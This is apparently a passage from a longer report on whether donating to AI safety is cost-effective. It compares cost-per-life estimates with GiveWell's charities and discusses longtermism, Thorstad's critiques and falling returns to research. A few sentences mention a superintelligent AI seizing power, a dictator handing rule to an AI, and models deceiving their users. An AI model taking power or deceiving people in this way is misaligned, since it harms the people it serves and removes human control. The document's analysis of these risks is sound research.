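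Most of that value lies in the future, because Hazem counts about 90 billion people, including later generations. Counting only the 8 billion alive today would reduce it to about $1.2 million. The 0.75% risk figure was also a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, whose published figure was 25%, and when a Samotsvety member pointed this out, he couldn't say where the number had come from. Correcting the risk alone would multiply the result by 33. Hazem warned that other inputs were probably wrong too, and now endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

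His assumption that doubling the research removes 5% of the risk can be turned into a cost per life saved. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, doubling the field's 15,000 researcher-years would cost $3 billion. If the risk is 0.75%, removing 5% of it would save, on average, 3 million people alive today, at $1,000 each. If the risk is 3%, each life would cost $250. Even this modest-sounding assumption makes AI safety look many times more cost-effective than malaria medicine.

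*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the effect of a career in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one saves 8,000 people alive today in expectation. In the simplest of its three models, growth in the field from 350 to 10,000 people removes ten percentage points of risk, so each extra career averts about 10 microdooms, or saves 80,000 lives. Another model assumes that the 350 people then in the field were already removing ten points between them. Its average of 286 microdooms per person is ten points divided by 350, so anyone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the result. Even if the assumption is right, the average doesn't show how much risk one more researcher would remove.

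In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) estimated the cost per life directly. He started with an old guess by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years and used Ord's 10% estimate of the risk, so $3 billion would save 8 million lives at $375 each. It wasn't clear whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. Lifland chose the first, more cautious reading, and the second would have given $37.50 per life.

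Using similar methods, Lifland estimated a cost per life saved of $450 for animal welfare (converted into human lives), $1,000 for preventing engineered pandemics and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war, compared with GiveWell's $4,500. The inputs were so weak that he treated results within a factor of 10 to 100 as roughly equal, and he did not conclude that AI safety was the most cost-effective cause. He also argued that a strong preference for reducing existential risk probably depends on caring about future people.

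*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares spending on the far future with spending on malaria nets, which it assumes save one life per $4,000. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the critical essay *Against Longtermism*, supposes that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. On that assumption, a $10,000 gift would be worth 100,000 lives if a quadrillion people are still to come. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same assumption gives 80,000 lives for $1 billion, or $12,500 per life, about three times the cost with nets.

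Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for asteroid detection is better grounded than estimates for AI safety, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill still had to assume how much a warning would help. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. They estimate that each $100 spent on the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because such collisions are so rare, that is about $25 million per life saved, counting only people alive today. The quality of the evidence about a risk doesn't determine how much it costs to reduce, so weak evidence about AI doesn't show that AI safety work is ineffective.

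All these AI estimates also assume that the work helps. In a comment on Hazem's model, Michael Dickens, who researches where to donate, said its biggest gap was that it left out possible harm. He believes much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If he is right about a particular grant, the share of risk it removes is negative, and the grant does more harm the more likely a catastrophe is.

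### What governments should pay

Economists have made a different kind of case, based on what people will pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preparing for pandemics and detecting them early, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people over the decade at about 1.85%, and expect the package to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points.

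Their calculation goes as follows:

- A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine of the world's people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life saved is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

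About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate of the reduction in risk is 0.5 percentage points, rather than 0.1. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

They defend the 0.1 points with a thought experiment about a vast number of worlds that differ only in the things we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000, which they say "seems plausible". The claim may well be plausible, but it is a judgement about the whole package, and they don't say how much of the reduction comes from the money for AI.

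Jones applies the same approach to AI alone. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. His rule for the best level of spending is:

spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for the average American. He first supposes that 1% more spending lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.01%, which gives a responsiveness of 0.01. If the risk is 1%, multiplying responsiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk. His full model gives a baseline of 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The average across many simulations is more than 8%, and he finds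 the case for spending weak only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

Jones's baseline assumes that half of the 1% risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of the total risk. No data support either assumption, so Jones tries a wide range of values for both. American GDP is about $28 trillion a year. If that sum removed a quarter of a 1% risk, it would save 20 million lives worldwide, at $1.4 million each. The spending is worthwhile for a government that values a life at $10 million, but a donor could save about 280 lives through GiveWell's charities for $1.4 million.

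Shulman and Thornley's package also costs far more per life than GiveWell's charities. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives at $80,000 each. At their best estimate of 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. The AI part could cost much less per life than the package's average. To match GiveWell's charities at $5,000 a life, its $10 billion would have to save 2 million lives by lowering the risk by 0.04 points. That is 40% of the package's minimum effect, but only 8% of their best estimate. Their case for government spending is strong, but it doesn't settle whether a private donor should choose AI safety over malaria medicine.

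### The estimates side by side

The next table converts the estimates to the same units, using the $200,000 price per researcher-year for Hazem's model and a 10% risk for Greaves and MacAskill's.

| Estimate | Share of the risk removed per $1 billion | Cost per life, people alive today | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazem, original inputs | 1.7% | $1,000 | a suggestion in a forum comment |
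| Lifland | 0.33% | $375 | an old guess by 80,000 Hours |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package, minimum effect | 0.014% | $80,000 | the authors' judgement |
| Greaves and MacAskill, earlier version | 0.01% | $12,500 | a supposition |
| Jones, baseline | 0.0009% | $1.4 million | an assumed value |

The largest share is nearly 2,000 times the smallest, while the highest probability of catastrophe is about 66 times the lowest, so the effect of money is the input that affects the answer most. Some of the difference arises because the sums range from $1 billion to a year of American GDP, and very large budgets have to pay for less promising work. But none of the shares is based on the observed results of AI safety spending. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a paper that used an older model of AI safety and got $16 to $12,000 per life, which could make AI safety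 far more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities or less cost-effective.

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for individual AI safety charities, and hardly anyone does. Dickens replied that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour and that rough estimates would rest on made-up inputs that readers would disagree about widely, although he thinks people should attempt more of them. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and used to work at GiveWell, pointed out that the field changes too fast for the kind of evidence GiveWell uses. One study GiveWell relies on took about eight years to complete and publish, while an AI research method can go in and out of fashion within a few years. A group that works with one political party may also lose most of its influence at the next election.

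Some funders make estimates privately. Longview Philanthropy uses them to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. A staff member at Manifund, a platform for funding projects, suggested large funders have little reason to publish theirs, because they will raise money anyway and would risk criticism in a small field where people know one another. He and Marcus Abramovitch have since published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thinks it could be useful to state a set of assumptions and then estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under them. Donors could then choose the assumptions closest to their own.

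## How much of the case rests on future generations?

An estimate of cost per life that counts only people alive today leaves out nearly everyone longtermists want to protect. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the two premises of the longtermist argument. The first is that an astronomical number of people could live in the future, and the second is that a benefit matters just as much whenever it arrives. If both are true, slightly raising the chance that those people will live could outweigh a large benefit to people alive now.

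The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between the first two. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater, because extinction would rule out any human history in the billion or more years that the Earth will stay habitable. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom suggested that altruists should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

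*The Case for Strong Longtermism* applies the same reasoning to AI. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of it. They then try three figures for the expected number of future people:

- On their main estimate of 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious computer programs, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.
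- On a low estimate of 10¹⁸, it is worth a million lives.
- On a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which is ten billion people a century for a million years on Earth, it is worth 100 lives.

The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives, so even on the restricted estimate AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective. The nets are more cost-effective if only people alive today count, so on these inputs the result depends on counting future people.

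### A future that might end at any time

A donor who averts a catastrophe this century saves the whole long future only if nothing else ends it later. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has built a critique of longtermism on this point. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

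v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if r is 20%, but 999 times as much if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing in later centuries.

- Humanity's chance of getting through this century rises by f × r.
- Getting through it secures this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r.
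- The donor's work is therefore worth f × r × v/r, or f × v.

Removing 1% of the risk is worth 0.01v, a hundredth of a century's value, whether r is 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, removing 1% of it averts more danger, but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. At ten billion lives a century, 0.01v is 100 million lives, which is a large benefit but not an astronomical one.

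High risk weakens the longtermist case more when the reduction is measured in percentage points. Lowering r by one point this century is worth 0.05v if r is 20%, but 0.5v if r is 2%. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and longtermists often cite such figures as evidence that the work is urgent. But unless they expect the danger to pass, such high risk also means that the future they hope to protect is likely to be shorter.

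Thorstad considers several ways to rescue the argument. Future centuries may be worth more than this one because they hold more people with better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, a 1% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 0.45v, and with the cube, about 6v. Value would grow with the cube if settlers set out in every direction at a fixed speed, but this growth would have to start soon to help the argument. Lowering the risk by 1% in every future century, instead of only this one, is still worth only about 0.05v.

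### If the danger passes

The best defense of the argument from future generations is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Removing 1% of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, as before, but survival now secures this century and a future worth 999v, for a total of 1,000v. The reduction is therefore worth 0.002 × 1,000v = 2v, which is 200 times its value when the risk stays at 20%.

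The result depends heavily on how soon the danger ends and how far the risk then falls. The table uses the formula in *High risk, low reward* for a 1% cut in a 20% risk.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.3v | 0.04v |
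| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 8v | 2.7v | 0.3v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

The 2v figure also depends on risk staying low for a long time. At 0.1% a century, humanity would survive for about 100,000 years on average, and nearly all of the 2v would come more than a thousand years from now. A donor who counts only the next thousand years would value the cut at about 0.02v, roughly twice its value under constant risk.

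### Why the risk might fall

Those who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to new technology. Later technology will be even more powerful, so they need some reason to expect the risk to fall. *High risk, low reward* examines three such reasons.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, and later Ord, hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its powers. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail, and examines how much unity would reduce the risk. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even compared with a country that has only 5%, a single world government would have just 20 times as many people to protect, and so about 20 times the reason to reduce the risk. That would help, but the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

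Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument from economics is better developed. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society shifts its spending towards safety. In his model, existential risk may rise for a time and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects, first, that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most, from AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. His second objection is that the model assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, although every country would rather leave the cost to others.

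Space settlement is the third reason. Living on several planets would protect humanity well against asteroids and volcanoes, because a catastrophe on one planet would spare the others. But Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they are thousands of years away.

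### Would safe AI end the danger?

Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the question is too large for the paper, but this possibility matters most to donors who favour AI safety.

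*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to his work, relies on this possibility. It argues that there is a real chance that very advanced AI would bring the risk of extinction close to zero for billions of years, and that even a modest chance is enough. The model supports this. If a donor gives a 10% chance to the time of perils with the 0.1% risk, and a 90% chance to constant risk, the 1% cut is worth about 0.21v, or 21 times its value under constant risk alone. If the donor gives the time of perils only a 1% chance, the cut is still worth about three times its value under constant risk alone.

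*The Case for Strong Longtermism* suggests that such a state could last because an AI system with power over civilisation could copy itself indefinitely, wouldn't age, and could monitor all of society. Those features would stabilise a terrible arrangement as much as a good one.

Making AI systems do what people intend wouldn't bring this about by itself. An obedient system would still be dangerous in the hands of a government at war, and faster research could bring new weapons sooner. Somebody would have to use the systems to prevent catastrophes everywhere, and keep doing so for thousands of years without becoming a tyrant. One commenter on the reply says the argument for longtermism began with the claim that dangerous technology threatens a large future, but now also depends on the claim that this technology, used well, would remove all the other dangers. The commenter thinks many funders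 would find this version much less attractive.

It would be overconfident to put the chance of a lasting fall in risk at zero, or even far below 1%. A chance of around 1% is enough to make future people important in the calculation, but it doesn't establish any particular multiple, because nobody has evidence about how stable a civilisation with superintelligent AI would be.

### Three disputed steps in the arithmetic

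In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists' calculations inflate the value of their work by many orders of magnitude.

He first argues that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a larger change than it sounds, because it refers to the risk of extinction accumulated over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. If the risk today is one in six, it would have to fall very far, and most of that fall would depend on later generations. The objection is fair, but it has less force if the risk will fall anyway, since a cut made this century would then carry through to most of the long future.

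*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low. It also suggests that a constant risk might be well below 0.1% a year. At 0.01% a year, humanity would face a risk of about 1% a century, and the future would be worth 99v. But a donor who accepts the 1% figure and also puts the risk from AI this century at 10% is assuming a time of perils, and needs a reason to expect the risk to fall.

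The second alleged mistake is to consider one risk in isolation from the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this assuming that total existential risk is 20% a century and that the spending lowers risk only in the present century. The cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 in global health. The correction is smaller for AI, because making AI safe would remove a larger share of the total risk. AI accounts for 10 of the nearly 17 percentage points in Ord's estimate, whereas biological catastrophe is a tiny part of the total in Thorstad's calculation.

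The third concerns how many people will be born. Bostrom's figures, and those of Greaves and MacAskill, are based on how many people a place could support. Birth rates suggest far fewer. The average number of children per woman has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the roughly two needed to keep a population steady. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, a few hundred thousand times fewer than Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

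Even the case based on space settlement looks weaker if settlers spread more slowly. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

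*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that such points may reduce the value by a few factors of ten, but replies that this hardly matters when the starting figure is 10⁵² future people. A 1% chance that humanity tries to fill the universe divides the total by only 100. Populations of conscious programs might also grow much faster than human ones, as Thorstad acknowledges. The arithmetic works, but it puts nearly all the value into unlikely scenarios of enormous size, and a donor may doubt whether anyone should act on those. Greaves herself is more cautious. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

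### The dispute in dollars

These disagreements can be expressed as a cost per life saved, like the charity estimates. The table shows that cost if $1 billion removes either 1% or 0.01% of the 10% risk from AI that Ord estimates. For future generations, the table counts each life the money makes possible as a life saved, and its constant-population scenarios assume ten billion lives per century.

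| People counted | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | $125 | $12,500 |
| Also 30 billion future people, following Geruso and Spears | $26 | $2,600 |
| All future people, if total risk stays at one in six per century | $17 | $1,700 |
| All future people, if risk falls to 0.1% after this century | $0.10 | $10 |
| 10¹⁴ future people, as in the restricted estimate of Greaves and MacAskill | $0.01 | $1 |

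If the money removes 1% of the risk, AI safety is far cheaper in every row than GiveWell's $5,000 per life, so the donor needs no view about the future. If it removes 0.01%, malaria charities are more cost-effective only in the row that counts just present people. The modest futures in the second and third rows raise AI safety's cost-effectiveness only about five- to eightfold, so they change the decision only for a donor whose present-generation estimate was already fairly close to GiveWell's.

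The comparison is somewhat unfair to global health because it gives malaria charities no credit for their effects on the future. Children who survive may have children themselves, and healthier countries may grow faster. Thorstad calls omitting these effects a strong concession to the longtermist.

### People who will never exist

All these calculations count it as a loss when a possible happy person never exists. Person-affecting views deny this, because they hold that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and failing to create people harms nobody. On these views, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm. A donor who holds such a view should therefore use only the first row of the table.

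Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument about extinction depends on rejecting these views. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they argue that the case for work on AI need not, because an AI takeover might not leave the universe empty. A superintelligent system that seized power might settle other planets in pursuit of its goals and create vast numbers of conscious workers, most of them probably AI systems. A dictator with the first such system might use it to rule a large human population and then hand power to it so that his ideology outlived him. Many beings would exist in any case, and work on AI could affect how well their lives go.

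That widens the appeal of AI safety, but it doesn't convince everybody. Different people would exist under a dictator's AI than in a free society, so it is hard to name anyone the dictatorship makes worse off. "Wide" person-affecting views avoid this problem by matching people in one future with people in the other and comparing their welfare. On "narrow" views, futures with different people in them can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible for that reason, but a donor who accepts one has no person-affecting reason to prefer the free society.

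The argument also affects the choice of what to fund. A dictator wants an AI system that does exactly as he intends, so research on making systems obedient may do nothing to stop him and could even help him. Policy work on who controls the systems addresses that danger more directly.

### Futures that might be bad

The models above also assume that v is positive, meaning that an average century contains more happiness than suffering. Some writers doubt this, because a future with many more conscious beings could contain much more misery among people under permanent oppression, animals, or AI systems whose suffering nobody notices or cares about. If v is negative, every result in the models changes sign. Preventing extinction then does harm in the long run, and a time of perils multiplies that harm by 200.

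Even if this worry is correct, some AI safety work is still worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if a long-lasting civilisation will exist in any case, making it less cruel is good even if it never becomes better than no civilisation at all. Bostrom likewise counts a permanently and badly flawed civilisation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. But research whose main effect is to keep humanity in existence would lose its appeal to donors, and work to prevent the worst kinds of future would become more appealing. No calculation can settle whether v is positive, because the answer depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness as well as on what the future holds.

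### What survives without future people

A donor who doesn't count benefits to future people can still give to AI safety on the grounds that an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people now alive. This argument requires a substantial risk and grants that reduce it enough to compete with malaria charities, but it doesn't require longtermism, a time of perils or any view about population. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

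Three other parts of the case fail if future people are not counted. The first is the claim that any reduction in risk, however tiny, does more good than helping the poor. Without future people, AI safety work can save at most about eight billion lives, so a grant that reduces the risk by too little does less good than the same money spent on malaria nets.

If donors leave future generations out of the calculation, killing everyone is only about 1% worse than killing 99% of people. They then have less reason to favour AI over pandemics or nuclear war, which may be more likely to kill billions than to kill everyone. The same reasoning strengthens the case for AI safety work that prevents smaller disasters, because its value rises in proportion to the lives at risk.

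The date of an AI catastrophe matters more to a donor who counts only people alive today than to a longtermist. Most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2090, so this donor cares much less about a catastrophe then than about one in 2035. A longtermist cares almost equally about both.

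## How fast do the returns to research funding fall?

A malaria charity knows roughly what its next million dollars will buy. Each $1 million pays for about 170,000 nets until the charity runs out of places where malaria is common. Research funders can't make a similar prediction. Nobody knows whether finding a reliable way to control very capable AI systems would cost $100 million or $100 billion, or whether such a way exists, and most projects that look for one will fail. The tenth billion dollars will probably remove a smaller share of the risk than the first, and a donor who gives just as Anthropic's shareholders start to give needs to know how much smaller.

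Failed research is also hard to interpret. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches without knowing how good each one is or how hard the problem is. When one fails, either it was a bad approach or the problem is harder than it looked. The best strategy in the model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to earlier ones. A series of failed grants is therefore only weak evidence that a field is hopeless.

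### A prior for problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to quantify this kind of ignorance in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. He assumes that every problem has a difficulty, which is the amount of spending needed to solve it completely, and that spending any less achieves nothing. We can estimate that amount fairly well for a project such as giving every child a laptop, but we don't even know how many zeros it has for nuclear fusion or for writing down a precise description of human values.

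Someone that ignorant has no reason to think the difficulty more likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million than between $1 billion and $10 billion. Their prior (what they believe before any work starts) should therefore give every tenfold range the same probability. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that total spending of z solves the problem is the share of the range that z has covered on a logarithmic scale:

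chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling z adds ln 2 ÷ ln(y/x), however large z already was. Such returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of total spending buys the same amount of progress.

Suppose the research spending needed to solve a problem is between $10 million and $100 billion, with a 25% chance that it falls in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Each doubling of spending then raises the chance of success by about 7.5 percentage points. Going from $10 million to $20 million costs an extra $10 million, while going from $5 billion to $10 billion costs an extra $5 billion for the same gain, so each extra dollar raises the chance of success by only 1/500 as much.

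A donor who arrives partway also knows that nobody has solved the problem yet. Cotton-Barratt removes the part of the range that spending has already ruled out and rescales the rest, which gives:

chance of success from the next dollar = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

If the problem is still unsolved after $1 billion has been spent, the next $1 million raises the chance of solving it by about 0.022 percentage points, or 1 in 4,600. If it is still unsolved after $10 billion, that increase falls to about 0.0043 percentage points, or 1 in 23,000.

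Total spending has risen tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion, but the value of the next $1 million has fallen only fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, $1 million is a tenth as large an increase when the total is ten times as large, which alone would cut its chance of solving the problem tenfold. But after $1 billion, there was a 50% chance that the solution would come before spending reached $10 billion and a 50% chance that it would come between $10 billion and $100 billion. Since the first $10 billion didn't produce it, the probability for the second range has doubled to 100%, and a tenfold cut combined with a doubling is a fivefold fall.

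That consolation depends on being sure that $100 billion would be enough. The table shows what the next $1 million buys under other priors.

| Belief about the difficulty | Next $1 million, unsolved after $1 billion | Next $1 million, unsolved after $10 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenfold step equally likely, up to $100 billion | 0.022 points | 0.0043 points | falls 5-fold |
| The same, up to $1 trillion | 0.014 points | 0.0022 points | falls 6.7-fold |
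| As in the top row, but with a 50% chance that no budget would work | 0.0072 points | 0.0009 points | falls 8-fold |
| Pareto distribution, with no upper limit | 0.022 points | 0.0022 points | falls 10-fold |
| Bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on $10 billion | 0.012 points | 0.0035 points | falls 3.6-fold |
| Every dollar figure up to $100 billion equally likely | 0.0010 points | 0.0011 points | rises slightly |

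The bell curve has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The Pareto distribution assumes even less knowledge, with no idea of the problem's scale. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is then α/z, where α describes how quickly large difficulties become less likely. The table uses α = 0.217 to match the top row at $1 billion. Benya Fallenstein and Alex Mennen suggested this distribution for the difficulty of building general AI.

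Returns don't fall at all for someone who thinks every cost up to $100 billion is equally likely, but that person must start out 90% sure that $10 billion won't be enough, which is a strong opinion about the problem. Under the less informative priors, returns fall 5- to 10-fold. Doubt about whether a solution exists lowers the value of research more than doubt about its cost does. After $1 billion has been spent, raising the upper limit on the cost from $100 billion to $1 trillion cuts the chance that the next million dollars will solve the problem by a third, while a 50% prior chance that the problem is impossible cuts it by two-thirds.

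A fall of this size can matter to a donor comparing causes. If AI safety work saved a life for $375 when the field had spent $1 billion, as in Lifland's estimate, a 5-fold fall in returns would raise the cost to about $1,900 by the time spending reached $10 billion, and a 10-fold fall would raise it to $3,750. Both are below GiveWell's figure of $5,000. But if the cost started at $1,000 per life, a 5-fold fall would raise it to $5,000, which matches GiveWell's.

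### Deadlines, sequence and adoption

Many research problems have no deadline. Someone will probably solve them eventually, and extra money brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt applies this to nuclear fusion. He supposes the world spends $5 billion a year on it, success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has spent so far. Dividing half of $1 trillion by $5 billion and by ln 100 gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

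A method for controlling AI may be useless if it arrives after the systems that need it, so the value of a donation depends on how much the field will have spent by then. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion without success and will have spent $10 billion when dangerous systems arrive, whatever any single donor does. An extra $1 million then raises the final total to $10.001 billion. It makes a difference only if solving the problem takes more than $10 billion but no more than $10.001 billion. The chance of that is 0.0022 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.022 calculated from the field's present size. The lower figure applies to donors who expect much more money to go into AI safety, unless their own money can do something that later money can't.

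Early money can often buy progress that later money can't. Some research must happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment decides the design of the next, and experienced people have to train new ones. Ten times the budget in a single year therefore won't buy ten times the progress. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives this as a reason to spend quickly. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient considers money received today worth more than money received in two years, though it doesn't estimate how much more. To offset the tenfold difference in the example completely, an early dollar would have to be worth ten times as much as a late one.

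Partial progress is valuable in much AI safety research. A training method that halves how often a model deceives its users, for example, has some value even if nobody ever finds a complete solution. A laboratory may also produce little until it has enough computing power and senior staff, so a grant that gets it to that point can do more good than the one before it, even if returns are falling across the field as a whole.

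A solution also helps only if AI companies adopt it. If there is only a 20% chance that they would, every figure in the table shrinks to a fifth. The rate at which returns fall stays the same, but the chance of adoption affects how research compares with policy work, which can raise that chance. Suppose research has a 50% chance of success and the companies have a 20% chance of adopting the result, for an overall chance of 10%. Raising the chance of research success by one point adds 0.2 points to the total, while raising the chance of adoption by one point adds 0.5. Under those assumptions, policy work is the more cost-effective choice unless a point of adoption costs more than two and a half times as much as a point of research success.

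### What the history of science suggests

Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to funding a whole field, which contains many problems, should also be roughly logarithmic. If a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful, researchers who start with the cheapest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each batch yields the same benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much.

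The pattern holds fairly well if researchers choose problems in a different order. In one of his examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers work on all of them at once. The next unit of effort is about a quarter as productive after 1,000 units as after 200, while logarithmic returns would make it a fifth as productive. The argument assumes that harder problems are, on average, no more valuable than easy ones. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. *Economic returns of research* (Sornette and Zajdenweber, 1998) connects the returns to research with a Pareto law, in which a few very large values can make up most of the total. In such a field, a smooth curve describes the average of many possible histories and is little help in predicting what the next grant will achieve.

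The historical evidence Cotton-Barratt collects broadly supports him. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that scientific fields made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while their resources grew exponentially, which is what would happen if returns were logarithmic. American regulators have approved roughly the same number of new drugs each year while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

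None of this is a clean test of how fast returns fall. Drug approvals could have slowed for several reasons besides the exhaustion of easy discoveries. Counts of first-rate discoveries depend on who does the counting, and a historian who lists the ten best results of each decade will find steady progress even if the pace of discovery changed. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of economists' methods, describes many difficulties in choosing what to measure. Economists usually measure input in dollars or full-time researchers and output in patents or productivity growth, but AI safety research has no accepted measure of output.

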